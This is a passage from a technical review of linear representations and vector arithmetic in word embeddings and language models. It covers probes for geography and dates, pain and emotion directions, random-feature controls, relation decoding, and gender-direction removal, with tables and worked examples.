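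An average of words can't show which of several places called Paris a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, trained on the words around links to the article and on the articles it links with. These are the results for names that have such a vector:

| Vectors | R², latitude and longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
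|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B, hidden states | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B, hidden states | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia, a smaller language model, on R² for coordinates and come close to Llama-2 on dates. But Pythia's median error on places is about half that of the article vectors. The R² scores are still nearly the same because R² depends heavily on the largest errors. It is therefore fair to say that static vectors achieve "most of the performance" when measured by R², but not when measured by median error in distance.

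### Sorting into countries and centuries

To find out what a high R² requires, Barenholtz computed how well a predictor would do if someone told it each place's true country and it always answered with the average position of that country's training places. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2, without telling any two places in a country apart. A predictor that knew only the century of each death scored 1.00 after rounding. Death years that spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while those of the figures with an article vector have one of 482 years, so

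$$R^2\approx 1-\frac{29^2}{482^2}\approx 0.996$$

So a score of 0.9 on these data could come entirely from sorting names into groups. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, though GloVe's were lower, at 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, Llama-2's correlation was 0.12.

These figures understate how much local geography the hidden states contain, because getting the order of towns in France right barely reduces the error of a probe fitted to the whole world. After Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's hidden states that a place's country could linearly predict, a newly fitted probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53.

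Barenholtz also held out whole continents. Every set of vectors then predicted the missing coordinates less accurately than their average would have, so R² was negative: −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors. This test is harder than leaving out one country, whose neighbors remain in the training data. When the Americas are missing, most of the longitudes the probe has to predict lie outside the range it was fitted on. A model could have a good layout of the world in its own coordinates and still fail. But the result does show that the ordinary scores aren't evidence of a map that extends to unseen regions.

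Llama-2 kept a small advantage on dates. With whole periods held out, its R² was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for Pythia and below zero for all the static vectors.

Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding can't establish that language models have world models, not that they lack them. The article vectors have an unfair advantage because someone has already identified the place or person, and because both the vectors and the dataset come from Wikipedia. But averaging weakens the baseline by discarding word order and pooling all the senses of a word. The largest language model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ more from static vectors.

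Word statistics can contain a rough map if the text does, so the contrast Gurnee and Tegmark draw between superficial statistics and a representation of the real world is also open to question. A probe can find much of the same geography in static vectors, without Llama-2's many layers. The geography in Llama-2 is still real, but the probe's score can't be evidence of what those layers add.

### Pain and emotion

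The same question arises for properties that people associate with inner states. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg reported that 25 language models separate sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", from sentences about fear, sadness, harmless sensations and other topics. They computed a direction, without fitting weights, by subtracting the average hidden state of the control sentences from that of the pain sentences after removing the main directions along which the controls vary. They then scored new sentences by their position along it.

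When Barenholtz did the same with averaged word vectors, a pain sentence scored higher than a control sentence 85 to 88% of the time, compared with 91 to 100% for the language models and 73% for a keyword classifier. The language models had a larger advantage in separating pain from intense but pleasant experiences. The averaged vectors did this only 66 to 71% of the time, whereas the direction in every language model separated the two.

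The pain direction's low similarity to fear, an apparent sign that it was specific to pain, depended on the control sentences used to build it. In the language models, its average cosine with a direction for fear was only 0.12. But some of the controls were about fear, so subtracting them also removed much of what pain and fear have in common. For example, suppose neutral sentences lie at (0, 0), fear at (1, 0) and pain at (1, 1), so the fear direction, measured from neutral, is (1, 0). Pain minus neutral has a cosine of 0.71 with the fear direction, but pain minus fear is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it. In a second version of the paper, Tagliabue and colleagues measured both directions from neutral sentences, and the average cosine in the language models rose to 0.58. In static vectors, it rose from between −0.01 and 0.05 to between 0.54 and 0.61.

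Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, without using the emotion's name or a synonym. They found directions in the model's hidden states that identify the emotions and influence its output, but they don't claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that the directions influence output but finds no sign of the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that mark emotions in animals.

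The ban on naming the emotion was meant to ensure that the directions encode concepts rather than words. Barenholtz objects that it leaves the surrounding vocabulary in place. A story can convey desperation without the word *desperate* by describing a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. The original stories weren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model under the same instructions. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Even directions built only from the vectors of the emotion words, such as *desperate*, identified it 28 to 33% of the time.

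Because the stories are different, this result can't show how much better Claude does than static vectors. It does show that leaving out the emotion's name isn't enough to rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. Barenholtz points to tests that word averages can't pass, such as scenarios that change one quantity but keep almost all the wording the same. No such baseline can account for the effects of these directions on behavior either.

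### What random features allow

Static vectors come from training, but Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that a network with random weights can also pass a linear probe. Each entry of the network's output is a random function of the input, and the probe computes a weighted sum of these entries. With enough entries, such a sum can approximate almost any smooth property of the input.

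Kutluozen and colleagues demonstrated this with points in a square. They encoded each point with a fixed set of 256 random waves and passed the result through a network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 outputs, a linear probe recovered both of the point's coordinates almost perfectly. The probe did no better on a network trained to report the coordinates. They used three further measures to tell the two networks apart.

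*Reverse prediction* predicts the whole vector from the properties, instead of the properties from the vector, and measures the share of the vector's variance that the properties account for. Suppose 2 of a vector's 100 entries hold the two coordinates and the other 98 hold unrelated quantities with the same variance. An ordinary probe has an R² of 1, but reverse prediction has an R² of 0.02 (2/100). With 1,024 outputs, the random network scored about 0.2. The trained network scored 0.78, or 0.99 when training also penalized large weights.

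*Spectral concentration* measures how well the properties account for the vector's strongest principal components. It takes as many components as there are properties, rescales them to equal variance and averages the share of each that the properties predict. *Transfer* tests whether a probe fitted under one condition still works under another.

Kutluozen and colleagues applied these measures to image models, not language models. Their main test images were 20,000 drawings of people and animals in two visual styles, with 12 position coordinates to recover. These are the results for DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, and for the same network with random weights:

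| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse prediction, R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Transfer to the other style, correlation | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Training clearly adds something, and the ordinary probe understates how much. But the positions still account for less than a third of the variance that any 12 properties could, so they are far from the main thing the model encodes. The random network's ordinary score also rose from 0.33 with a fixed penalty for large weights to 0.66 with a tuned one, so a carelessly fitted control can exaggerate the benefit of training.

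A high score doesn't prove that a network learned anything. On very simple images of a single shape, reverse prediction scored 0.61 for the random network and 0.09 for DINOv3. This may be because a random network's output stays close to its input, and the shape's position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels. A low score shows only that the properties don't dominate the vector, since a property encoded accurately along a curve also scores low.

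A property can be important even if it accounts for little of the variance. The gender axis in the Google News vectors accounts for only 0.57% of their variance, yet gender is one of the relations for which the arithmetic works best.

For language models, the random-feature argument is weaker when the input doesn't determine the property being probed, because a random network can expose only what its input determines. The position of an Othello board follows from the moves, but the probe on the untrained network still scored below simple guessing, so that network was far from having enough random features. A town's latitude doesn't follow from the spelling of its name, so a probe that works on new names must draw on something learned in training, although, as the static vectors show, this may be no more than word associations.

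### Probes and offsets compared

| | Offset arithmetic | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | Pairs of words that differ in one property | Many labeled examples |
| Can find | A step that carries over from one pair to another | Any property that a weighted sum can predict, even without a shared step |
| Can miss | Properties without natural pairs, such as latitude, and cycles such as the months | Properties that require multiplication, such as the color of an Othello disc |
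| Can falsely suggest | A shared step, when the words are just neighbors or form two separate groups | A map or concept in the model, when the layout comes from the labels or the signal from vocabulary |

If a probe succeeds on new items, that is good evidence that the information is present, and probes can test for many more properties than offsets can. But success is weak evidence about how the information is arranged, because training only has to find one direction that works and doesn't check whether equal differences in the property correspond to equal steps between vectors. Offsets that are more parallel for correct pairs than for shuffled ones are better evidence about arrangement. They are also harder to get through memorization, since computing them doesn't involve fitting anything to the pairs.

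Even when a vector offset and a trained probe both succeed, they can give different directions. For example, if *man* is at (0, 0), *woman* at (1, 1), *king* at (0, 3) and *queen* at (1, 4), both gender offsets are (1, 1), so the analogy works. But the vertical coordinate also varies with royalty, so a gender probe gives it no weight and learns the direction (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the offset. The probe classifies all four words correctly. Adding the offset to *king* gives *queen*, but adding the probe's direction gives (1, 3), which is equally far from *king* and *queen*.

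## Vector arithmetic inside large language models

Researchers do vector arithmetic on static embeddings after training, but a large language model adds vectors itself as it runs. It keeps one hidden state per token, and each layer adds two vectors to that state. The first comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and the second from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. If one of these vectors is roughly the same for Poland, China and other countries, and shifts the hidden state from each country to its capital, then the model is using something like a word2vec offset.

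### The step from country to capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found vector addition of this kind in GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer OpenAI model. They gave the model one solved example and then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they converted the hidden state into a prediction, using the part of the model that normally does this only after the last layer. For several layers the top prediction was *Poland*. At layer 19, the feed-forward network added its vector to the hidden state, and the top prediction changed to *Warsaw*.

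To test whether this vector works for other countries, they saved it and replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward networks with it while the model read strings such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". Nothing in that string suggests capital cities, but with the saved vector the model predicted *Beijing*. They repeated the test with a vector for capitalizing words and one for putting verbs in the past tense. The right word became the top prediction for 21.3% of countries, 53.5% of words to capitalize and 7.8% of verbs. The correct capital city typically rose from about 10th place to 3rd in the model's ranking of predictions.

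These scores are lower than ordinary analogy scores, but the test is harder because the model can predict any word in its vocabulary, including the input. For about 37% of the countries, the vector had no real effect and the top prediction usually remained the country itself, much as the arithmetic usually returns *king* when researchers allow input words as answers.

A constant vector can't contain a list of capitals. Let *h* be the hidden state, *o* the added vector and *u* the model's output vector for a candidate word *y*. If no other processing followed, the word's score would be

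$$(h+o)\cdot u_y=h\cdot u_y+o\cdot u_y$$

The last term is the same for every country. It can make capitals rank above other words, but only *h* can make *Beijing* rank above *Warsaw* when the country is China. Similarly, in static embeddings, the offset may supply only the category, while the pairing comes from the similarity between a country and its capital.

The vectors transferred less well in GPT-J, a larger model, where capitalizing words still worked but the effects on capital cities and past tenses were weak. Merullo and colleagues also checked six more tasks in GPT2-Medium for the typical sequence, in which the subject of the question becomes the top prediction before the answer does. They did not find it for people's nationalities, countries' languages or kinds of animals, where several inputs share an answer. Static offsets also have trouble with these relations. But having a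 different answer for each input doesn't guarantee the sequence, which appeared only some of the time for plurals.

The mechanism also seems limited to tasks that require recalling or transforming information. In BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, removing 24 feed-forward networks lowered accuracy by 17% when the model could copy a color word from the prompt, but by 73% when it had to capitalize the word.

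Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, prove that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can learn to do vector arithmetic. It learns to add a task vector to the vector of the word asked about when they train it on questions and answers, but memorizes details of individual words when they train it on bare word pairs. Their artificial data already contain the offset, because an answer's vector has the same components as the vector of the word asked about, with a larger share of the task's direction. The proof therefore explains how a network could learn to use an offset, but not why the vectors of real words have one.

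### One linear map per relation

An offset moves every subject by the same amount, so it can't send both Chicago and Springfield to Illinois, but a matrix can. For example, if Chicago is at (1, 2) and Springfield is at (1, 5), a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero sends both to (1, 0).

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested the kind of linear map that the study of pretraining frequency later used, with a matrix *W* and a constant *b* for each relation. They asked whether it can stand in for most of a model's layers. The map starts from the hidden state *s* at the subject's last token in a middle layer and approximates *F*(*s*), the final hidden state:

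$$F(s)\approx\beta Ws+b,\qquad W=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}J_i,\qquad b=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[F(s_i)-J_is_i\big]$$

Each *J* is a Jacobian, a table of how much every entry of the output changes when each entry of the input changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues compute it for eight example subjects and average the results, instead of training a probe on labels. The model rescales its vectors along the way, which makes the estimated changes too small, so the researchers multiply *W* by a constant β.

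They then applied each map to new subjects for which the model predicted the correct object, and counted how often the map and the model predicted the same next token. Across 47 relations in GPT-J, 48% had a map that matched the model's predictions for most subjects. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method matched the model's predictions more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies.

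Moving every subject by one fixed offset matched the model less often than the full method, which uses a matrix plus a constant. The full method also matched less often when applied to the subject's vector before the first layer, so the early layers add information the method needs. The constant may be unnecessary for word forms, since *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that a matrix alone worked nearly as well as a matrix plus a constant in GPT-J and Llama-7B. In these models, plurals and tenses might therefore depend more on multiplication than on addition, although they are the best cases for offsets in word embeddings.

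A linear map can also recover facts from a model's hidden states that the model fails to state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The map for the relation, applied to the hidden states of the subject's last mention, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time.

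### What newer tests say about the failures

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, argue that much of the difference in how well linear maps work across relations lies in the subject's hidden state rather than in the relation itself. They found the same wide spread in the newer model OLMo-3-7B, with linear maps matching the model for 87.5% of countries and capitals but only 7.5% of people and their fathers. They then tried to predict these scores without using the relation.

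Their method averages Jacobians over prompts of the form "France is known for", using other entities of the same type as the subject. It applies them to the difference between the subject's hidden state *s* and those of the other entities:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i\,(s-s_i)$$

Converted into a ranked list of words, the result should include those that set Russia apart from Spain or Italy, such as *Kremlin*. Rohweder and colleagues recorded how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked in this list. Across 28 relations, the ranks correlated at 0.74 with the success of the linear maps. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out each type of subject in turn, and rose to 0.78 when they adjusted for how common the answers were and how many subjects shared each one.

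A relation tends to look linear when the model already strongly associates the answer with the subject. This fits the link between linear maps and pretraining frequency, since a country and its capital often appear together. The exceptions depend on the number of possible answers. Maps from first names to gender did better than predicted because there are only two options, while maps to fathers, mothers and chief executives, which have hundreds, did worse.

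Some successes are also uninformative because the test checks only the first token. For the question of which university a person attended, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can match that token without encoding anything about the person.

The choice of method matters too. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, asked two models about whole sentences, for example whether a sentence was in the past, present or future tense. They trained a linear probe to predict the model's own answer probabilities from the hidden state of the sentence alone, without the question. A score of 1 means full agreement with the model's answers:

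| Property of the sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Tense | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Truth | above 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| Subjectivity | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The Jacobian method came close to these results only for truth. The gap is partly because the probe had an easier task. It learned from thousands of sentences and chose among at most 20 answers, whereas Hernandez and colleagues used eight examples and the whole vocabulary. Llama's result for subjectivity also shows that such a probe measures the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. Llama classified sentences slightly worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer, yet the probe predicted most of Llama's answers.

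Newer tests show that a linear map can fail to reproduce a relation because of the estimation method or the range of possible answers, not only because the model computes the relation non-linearly. Non-linear computation seemed to be the explanation in 2023, and it may still be the explanation for the relation between companies and their chief executives.

### Removing what the arithmetic doesn't need

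Analogy arithmetic can also fail on hidden states because they encode more than a word's meaning. A hidden state for *boat* also has to encode its spelling, its grammatical form and whatever helps to predict the next word. In the toy embedding, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is exactly *queen*, at (4, 3). If we add a third coordinate for spelling that is 6 for *woman* and 0 for the others, the result becomes (4, 3, 6), which is closer to *woman*, at (1, 3, 6), than to *queen*, at (4, 3, 0).

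Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, remove such information with the model's own weights. Earlier work had found two kinds of attention heads that copy words from earlier in a text. Concept heads copy a word's meaning, and token heads copy its exact form. What a head passes on is its input multiplied by two weight matrices, *V* and *O*, so adding up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads gives one matrix that extracts meaning:

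$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{80}O_jV_j$$

They multiply each word's hidden state *v* by *L*, do the arithmetic on the results, and check whether the nearest neighbor is *Beijing*:

$$L\,v_{\text{Athens}}-L\,v_{\text{Greece}}+L\,v_{\text{China}}\approx L\,v_{\text{Beijing}}$$

In Llama-2-7B, this raised nearest-neighbor accuracy from 47% with raw hidden states to 80%. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model did when it was given five solved examples. Token heads were better for changes in word form, such as *coding* minus *code* plus *dance*, which gives *dancing*. Plural nouns worked with either kind of head, but verb forms such as *searches* worked only with token heads. Opposites failed, as expected, because the step from *possible* to *impossible* would have to equal the step back.

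Discarding information can make a pattern appear by accident. In the extreme case, a matrix that sends every word to the same point makes every parallelogram perfect. An accident is less likely here because researchers had identified the heads by how they copy text, without reference to analogies, and the sum of all the model's heads did worse on most tasks. The matrix also worked with 256 of the 4,096 available dimensions.

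The scores aren't comparable with those for word embeddings, however, because the only candidate answers were the words in each task. The list of currencies, for example, has just 30 pairs. The experiment does show that a low score on raw hidden states is weak evidence against a regular offset within them. A researcher first has to find the relevant subspace, which differs between meaning and spelling.

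### Roles and rotations

A hidden state often has to encode several words at once, along with which word does what. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that it does so by combining *fillers* with *roles*. In the sequence 2, 1, 7, the digits are the fillers and the positions are the roles. Each has its own vector, and the model multiplies every entry of a filler *f* by every entry of its role *r* to form a small table. The representation is the sum of these tables:

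$$T(2,1,7)=f_2r_{1}^{\mathsf T}+f_1r_{2}^{\mathsf T}+f_7r_{3}^{\mathsf T}$$

The subscripts of *f* are digits and those of *r* are positions. Changing the second digit from 1 to 5 gives

$$T(2,5,7)-T(2,1,7)=(f_5-f_1)\,r_{2}^{\mathsf T}$$

and the other digits cancel. The same change in 3, 1, 0 gives the same difference, so the four sequences form a parallelogram. A linear map from the table to the hidden state preserves it. The theory also predicts that the same change in another position is a different step, because the role is different.

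In small networks trained to copy or reverse six numbers, vector arithmetic gave the right sequence 99.2% of the time, even when the input sequences were allowed as answers. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 in the embedding model ModernBERT. That is far above the 0.3 that Fournier and colleagues measured for inflections in word2vec. But the sentences all share one template, so far fewer things can disturb the offsets than in ordinary text.

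Parallelograms alone don't establish the filler-role account, because a simpler code with an unrelated vector for each combination, such as "5 in second place", would also produce them. Zhang and McCoy have some evidence for shared fillers, because their approximation still worked for combinations they had left out when fitting it. They did not test word pairs such as countries and capitals. For those, the account would hold only if words were sums of independent attributes, much as Korchinski and colleagues assume.

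Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, suggest replacing addition with rotation. Many models that produce one vector per sentence give every vector the same length, so the sentences lie on a sphere, and adding an offset would leave it. To learn a change such as negation, their method works as follows:

1. Rotate the sphere so that the original sentence lands on a fixed reference point, and rotate the negated sentence with it.
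2. Average the arcs from the reference point to the negated sentences.
3. For a new sentence, rotate this average arc back to the sentence's own position and follow it.

The direction of the step therefore depends on the sentence's position. Across seven languages and three models, the average cosine between the predicted vector and the vector of the actual rewritten sentence was 0.79 for negating statements, 0.78 for turning them into conditionals and 0.76 for making them more polite.

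The comparison with simpler methods gives little reason to prefer rotation. A baseline that uses the average difference between the vectors scored 0.97 on pairs of grammatically contrasting English sentences, the same as rotation. On pairs related in meaning, the baseline scored 0.83 and rotation 0.84. The two methods are nearly the same over short distances. For example, between unit vectors with a cosine of 0.8, the arc is 0.644 long and the straight line is 0.632. A sentence and its negation also share most of their words, so predicting no change might already score well, and neither baseline tests this.

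### Which angles mean anything

All these cosines depend on a choice of coordinates that the model's output doesn't determine. At the last layer, a language model gives token *y* a probability proportional to exp(*h*·*u*), where *h* is the final hidden state and *u* is the token's output vector. For any two tokens this implies

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}=h\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})$$

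The offset between the output vectors is thus an exact probe for the model's preference between the two words. As with skip-gram, however, stretching or slanting the space can change the angles between offsets without changing any probability, though parallel offsets stay parallel. Rohweder and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Emanuele Marconato and colleagues that, under suitable conditions, a linear relation that holds in one model also holds in every other model with the same output probabilities.

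Lee and colleagues' survey describes a way to choose the angles between vectors, which Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in 2024. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, words that differ only in that concept, such as *king* and *queen* for gender. They connect the claims that the pairs share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

The direction that measures a concept can differ from the direction that changes it, as with probes and offsets in word embeddings. Suppose the offset from *king* to *queen* is (1, 0) and the offset from *king* to its French translation *roi* is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the log odds of both *queen* and *roi* over *king* by 1. Adding (1, −1) changes only the gender, because it raises the log odds of *queen* over *king* by 1 and leaves those of *roi* over *king* unchanged.

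The causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product with one that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. In this example, the following rule does so:

$$\langle a,b\rangle=a^{\mathsf T}Mb,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

It gives 0 for (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying the gender offset by *M* gives (1, −1), the direction that changes gender alone. One way to estimate such an *M* from the whole vocabulary is whitening, which uses the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ of the output vectors. If a linear map *A* transforms these vectors, Σ changes with them, and the result stays the same:

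$$(Aa)^{\mathsf T}(A\Sigma A^{\mathsf T})^{-1}(Ab)=a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}b$$

Park, Choe and Veitch found shared directions in Llama-2-7B for concepts including gender, plurals, translation and capitals, but found none for parts and wholes. The directions for independent concepts were nearly perpendicular.

Golechha and Nandi objected in 2024 that perpendicularity is weak evidence, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.016, so the angle is within about a degree of 90. Later work by Golechha and colleagues showed that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts aren't independent. The objection doesn't weaken the evidence that pairs share a direction. In the same space, a cosine of 0.3 between two offsets would be about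 19 standard deviations from the average for random directions.

The theory also stops at the last layer, because the formula for the probabilities applies only there. The clearest empirical cases are in the middle. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probes for properties such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at layer 15, and most of the non-linear representations in their survey come from the last layer. A linear map from the middle to the end can partly bridge the gap. If the final state is approximately *Ws* + *b*, then

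$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}\approx s\cdot W^{\mathsf T}(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})+\text{constant}$$

so the final direction has a counterpart in the middle layer. This doesn't explain why linear structure should be clearer there. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information about the subject to make room for the next word. In GPT-J, their map for athletes and their sports worked up to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. When the sport came immediately after the athlete's name, so that the subject's hidden state also had to predict the answer, the map kept improving in later layers. Lee and colleagues still list the question as open.

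### New contexts and further training

A direction found in one kind of text may not work in another. Merullo and colleagues took a vector for capitals from a single question about Poland, and it worked in strings of unrelated words, which is good evidence that it is partly independent of context. Feucht and colleagues got much lower scores on currencies when they removed the introductory phrase "You will have to pay in", possibly because a word like *real* isn't recognizable as money by itself. Their scores on the best-known capitals were slightly higher without an introduction.

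Valer and colleagues asked two models, Llama and Gemma, whether a sentence was true, using the answers "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", or "Yes" and "No". Llama's answers were about equally easy to predict from the sentence in all three versions, while the predictability of Gemma's answers varied considerably, especially in early layers. These scores measure how readable each answer is, but equal scores don't mean that the directions are the same, because each set of answer words requires its own probe weights.

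Further training can change a direction substantially. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) took 400 prompts, half mathematics problems and half factual questions, and subtracted one group's average hidden state from the other's. Nabi did this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, and in a published version with additional reinforcement learning on mathematics. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.453 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. But a probe fitted to either model separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00.

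The directions are still far more alike than random ones would be in 1,024 dimensions, and the cosine alone can't establish whether the old direction would still sort the prompts. Hidden states also changed in general, with the two models' last-layer states for the same prompt having an average cosine of only 0.489. The distinction may also be superficial, since a classifier given only the words in the prompts reached an AUC of 0.99. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reasoning, but it does show that a distinction can stay linearly readable in a model while the direction that carries it changes, so a direction needs to be measured again if it is reused after further training.

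## Interventions on directions

A probe can detect a property in a part of the hidden state that the model doesn't use. Suppose two entries of a hidden state are both 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular, but later layers use only the first entry. A probe trained on the second entry would predict perfectly whether the subject is plural, yet setting that entry to 0 would leave the output unchanged. Setting the first entry to 0 would make the model follow a plural subject with a singular verb. Because the two entries always have the same value, finding out which one the model uses requires an intervention rather than a probe.

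### Removing a gender direction

The earliest well-known interventions of this kind were on word embeddings. Besides its biased analogies, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* proposed a way to take gender out of words like *nurse*. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed ten offsets, such as *she* minus *he* and *daughter* minus *son*, and took their first principal component as the gender direction *g*, with length 1. From every word that isn't gendered by definition, they subtracted the part that lies along *g*, then rescaled the result to length 1:

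$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

Each of these words then scores zero on the gender axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also connect neutral words to each other. In the original vectors, *receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*, and they attributed 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* to the gender direction.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much of this grouping survives the removal. They took the 500 words that had leaned most toward *he* and the 500 that had leaned most toward *she*, leaving out words gendered by definition. A program sorted the altered vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the leanings of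 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

For example, if gender is the first coordinate, the formula moves *nurse* from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) and *captain* from (−0.8, −0.6) to (0, −1), so the two words are still at opposite ends. When the formula is applied to real vectors, *nurse* ends up no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it stays near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

Some of what remains may be topic rather than gender. The most extreme words included *bra* and *breastfeeding* on one side and *rookie* and *training camp* on the other, so the clusters may partly separate clothing and family from sport. A program that screens job applications could still use those topics as a stand-in for gender. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it", so a direction can be enough to measure a property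 even when other parts of the vector also carry information about it.

### How many directions to remove

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a program find the directions instead of choosing them by hand. Their method, iterative null-space projection, repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Subtract from every vector the part that the classifier uses. What remains lies in the classifier's null space, where its weighted sums are all zero.
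3. Train a new classifier on the remaining vectors, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the most common label.

On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds of removing learned directions lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on masculine and feminine words from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because the method removes only what a linear classifier can detect. Removing ten learned directions left linear accuracy at 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing the offsets of ten hand-picked word pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues infer that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

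However, that number depends on the method. In the earlier example, *man* is at (0, 0), *woman* at (1, 1), *king* at (0, 3) and *queen* at (1, 4), and a probe for gender learns the direction (1, 0). Removing this direction leaves the vertical coordinates 0, 1, 3 and 4, and a new classifier can still use them to sort three of the four words correctly. Removing the offset (1, 1) instead puts *man* and *woman* at one point and *king* and *queen* at another, so a single step erases gender completely.

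Projecting out the difference between two groups' average vectors makes the averages equal, so any weighted sum of the coordinates has the same average in both groups. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and changes the neighbors of other words less. The number of rounds therefore doesn't measure how many directions gender occupies.

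Removing gender from word vectors can also show whether a program relies on it. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to identify people's professions from 393,423 short biographies. With vectors from BERT, a language model from Google, the rate at which the classifier recognized a person's profession typically differed by 18 percentage points between men and women. Removing gender from the vectors reduced that gap to under 10 points and lowered overall accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. The original classifier must have relied partly on gender, or on cues closely tied to it.

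### Removing grammar from a language model

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the same removal to BERT's task of predicting words. They removed a grammatical property from the last layer and measured how many words BERT still predicted correctly. Any removal does some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Without any removal, BERT scored 94%, which was high because its input included the word it had to predict.

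| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
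| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

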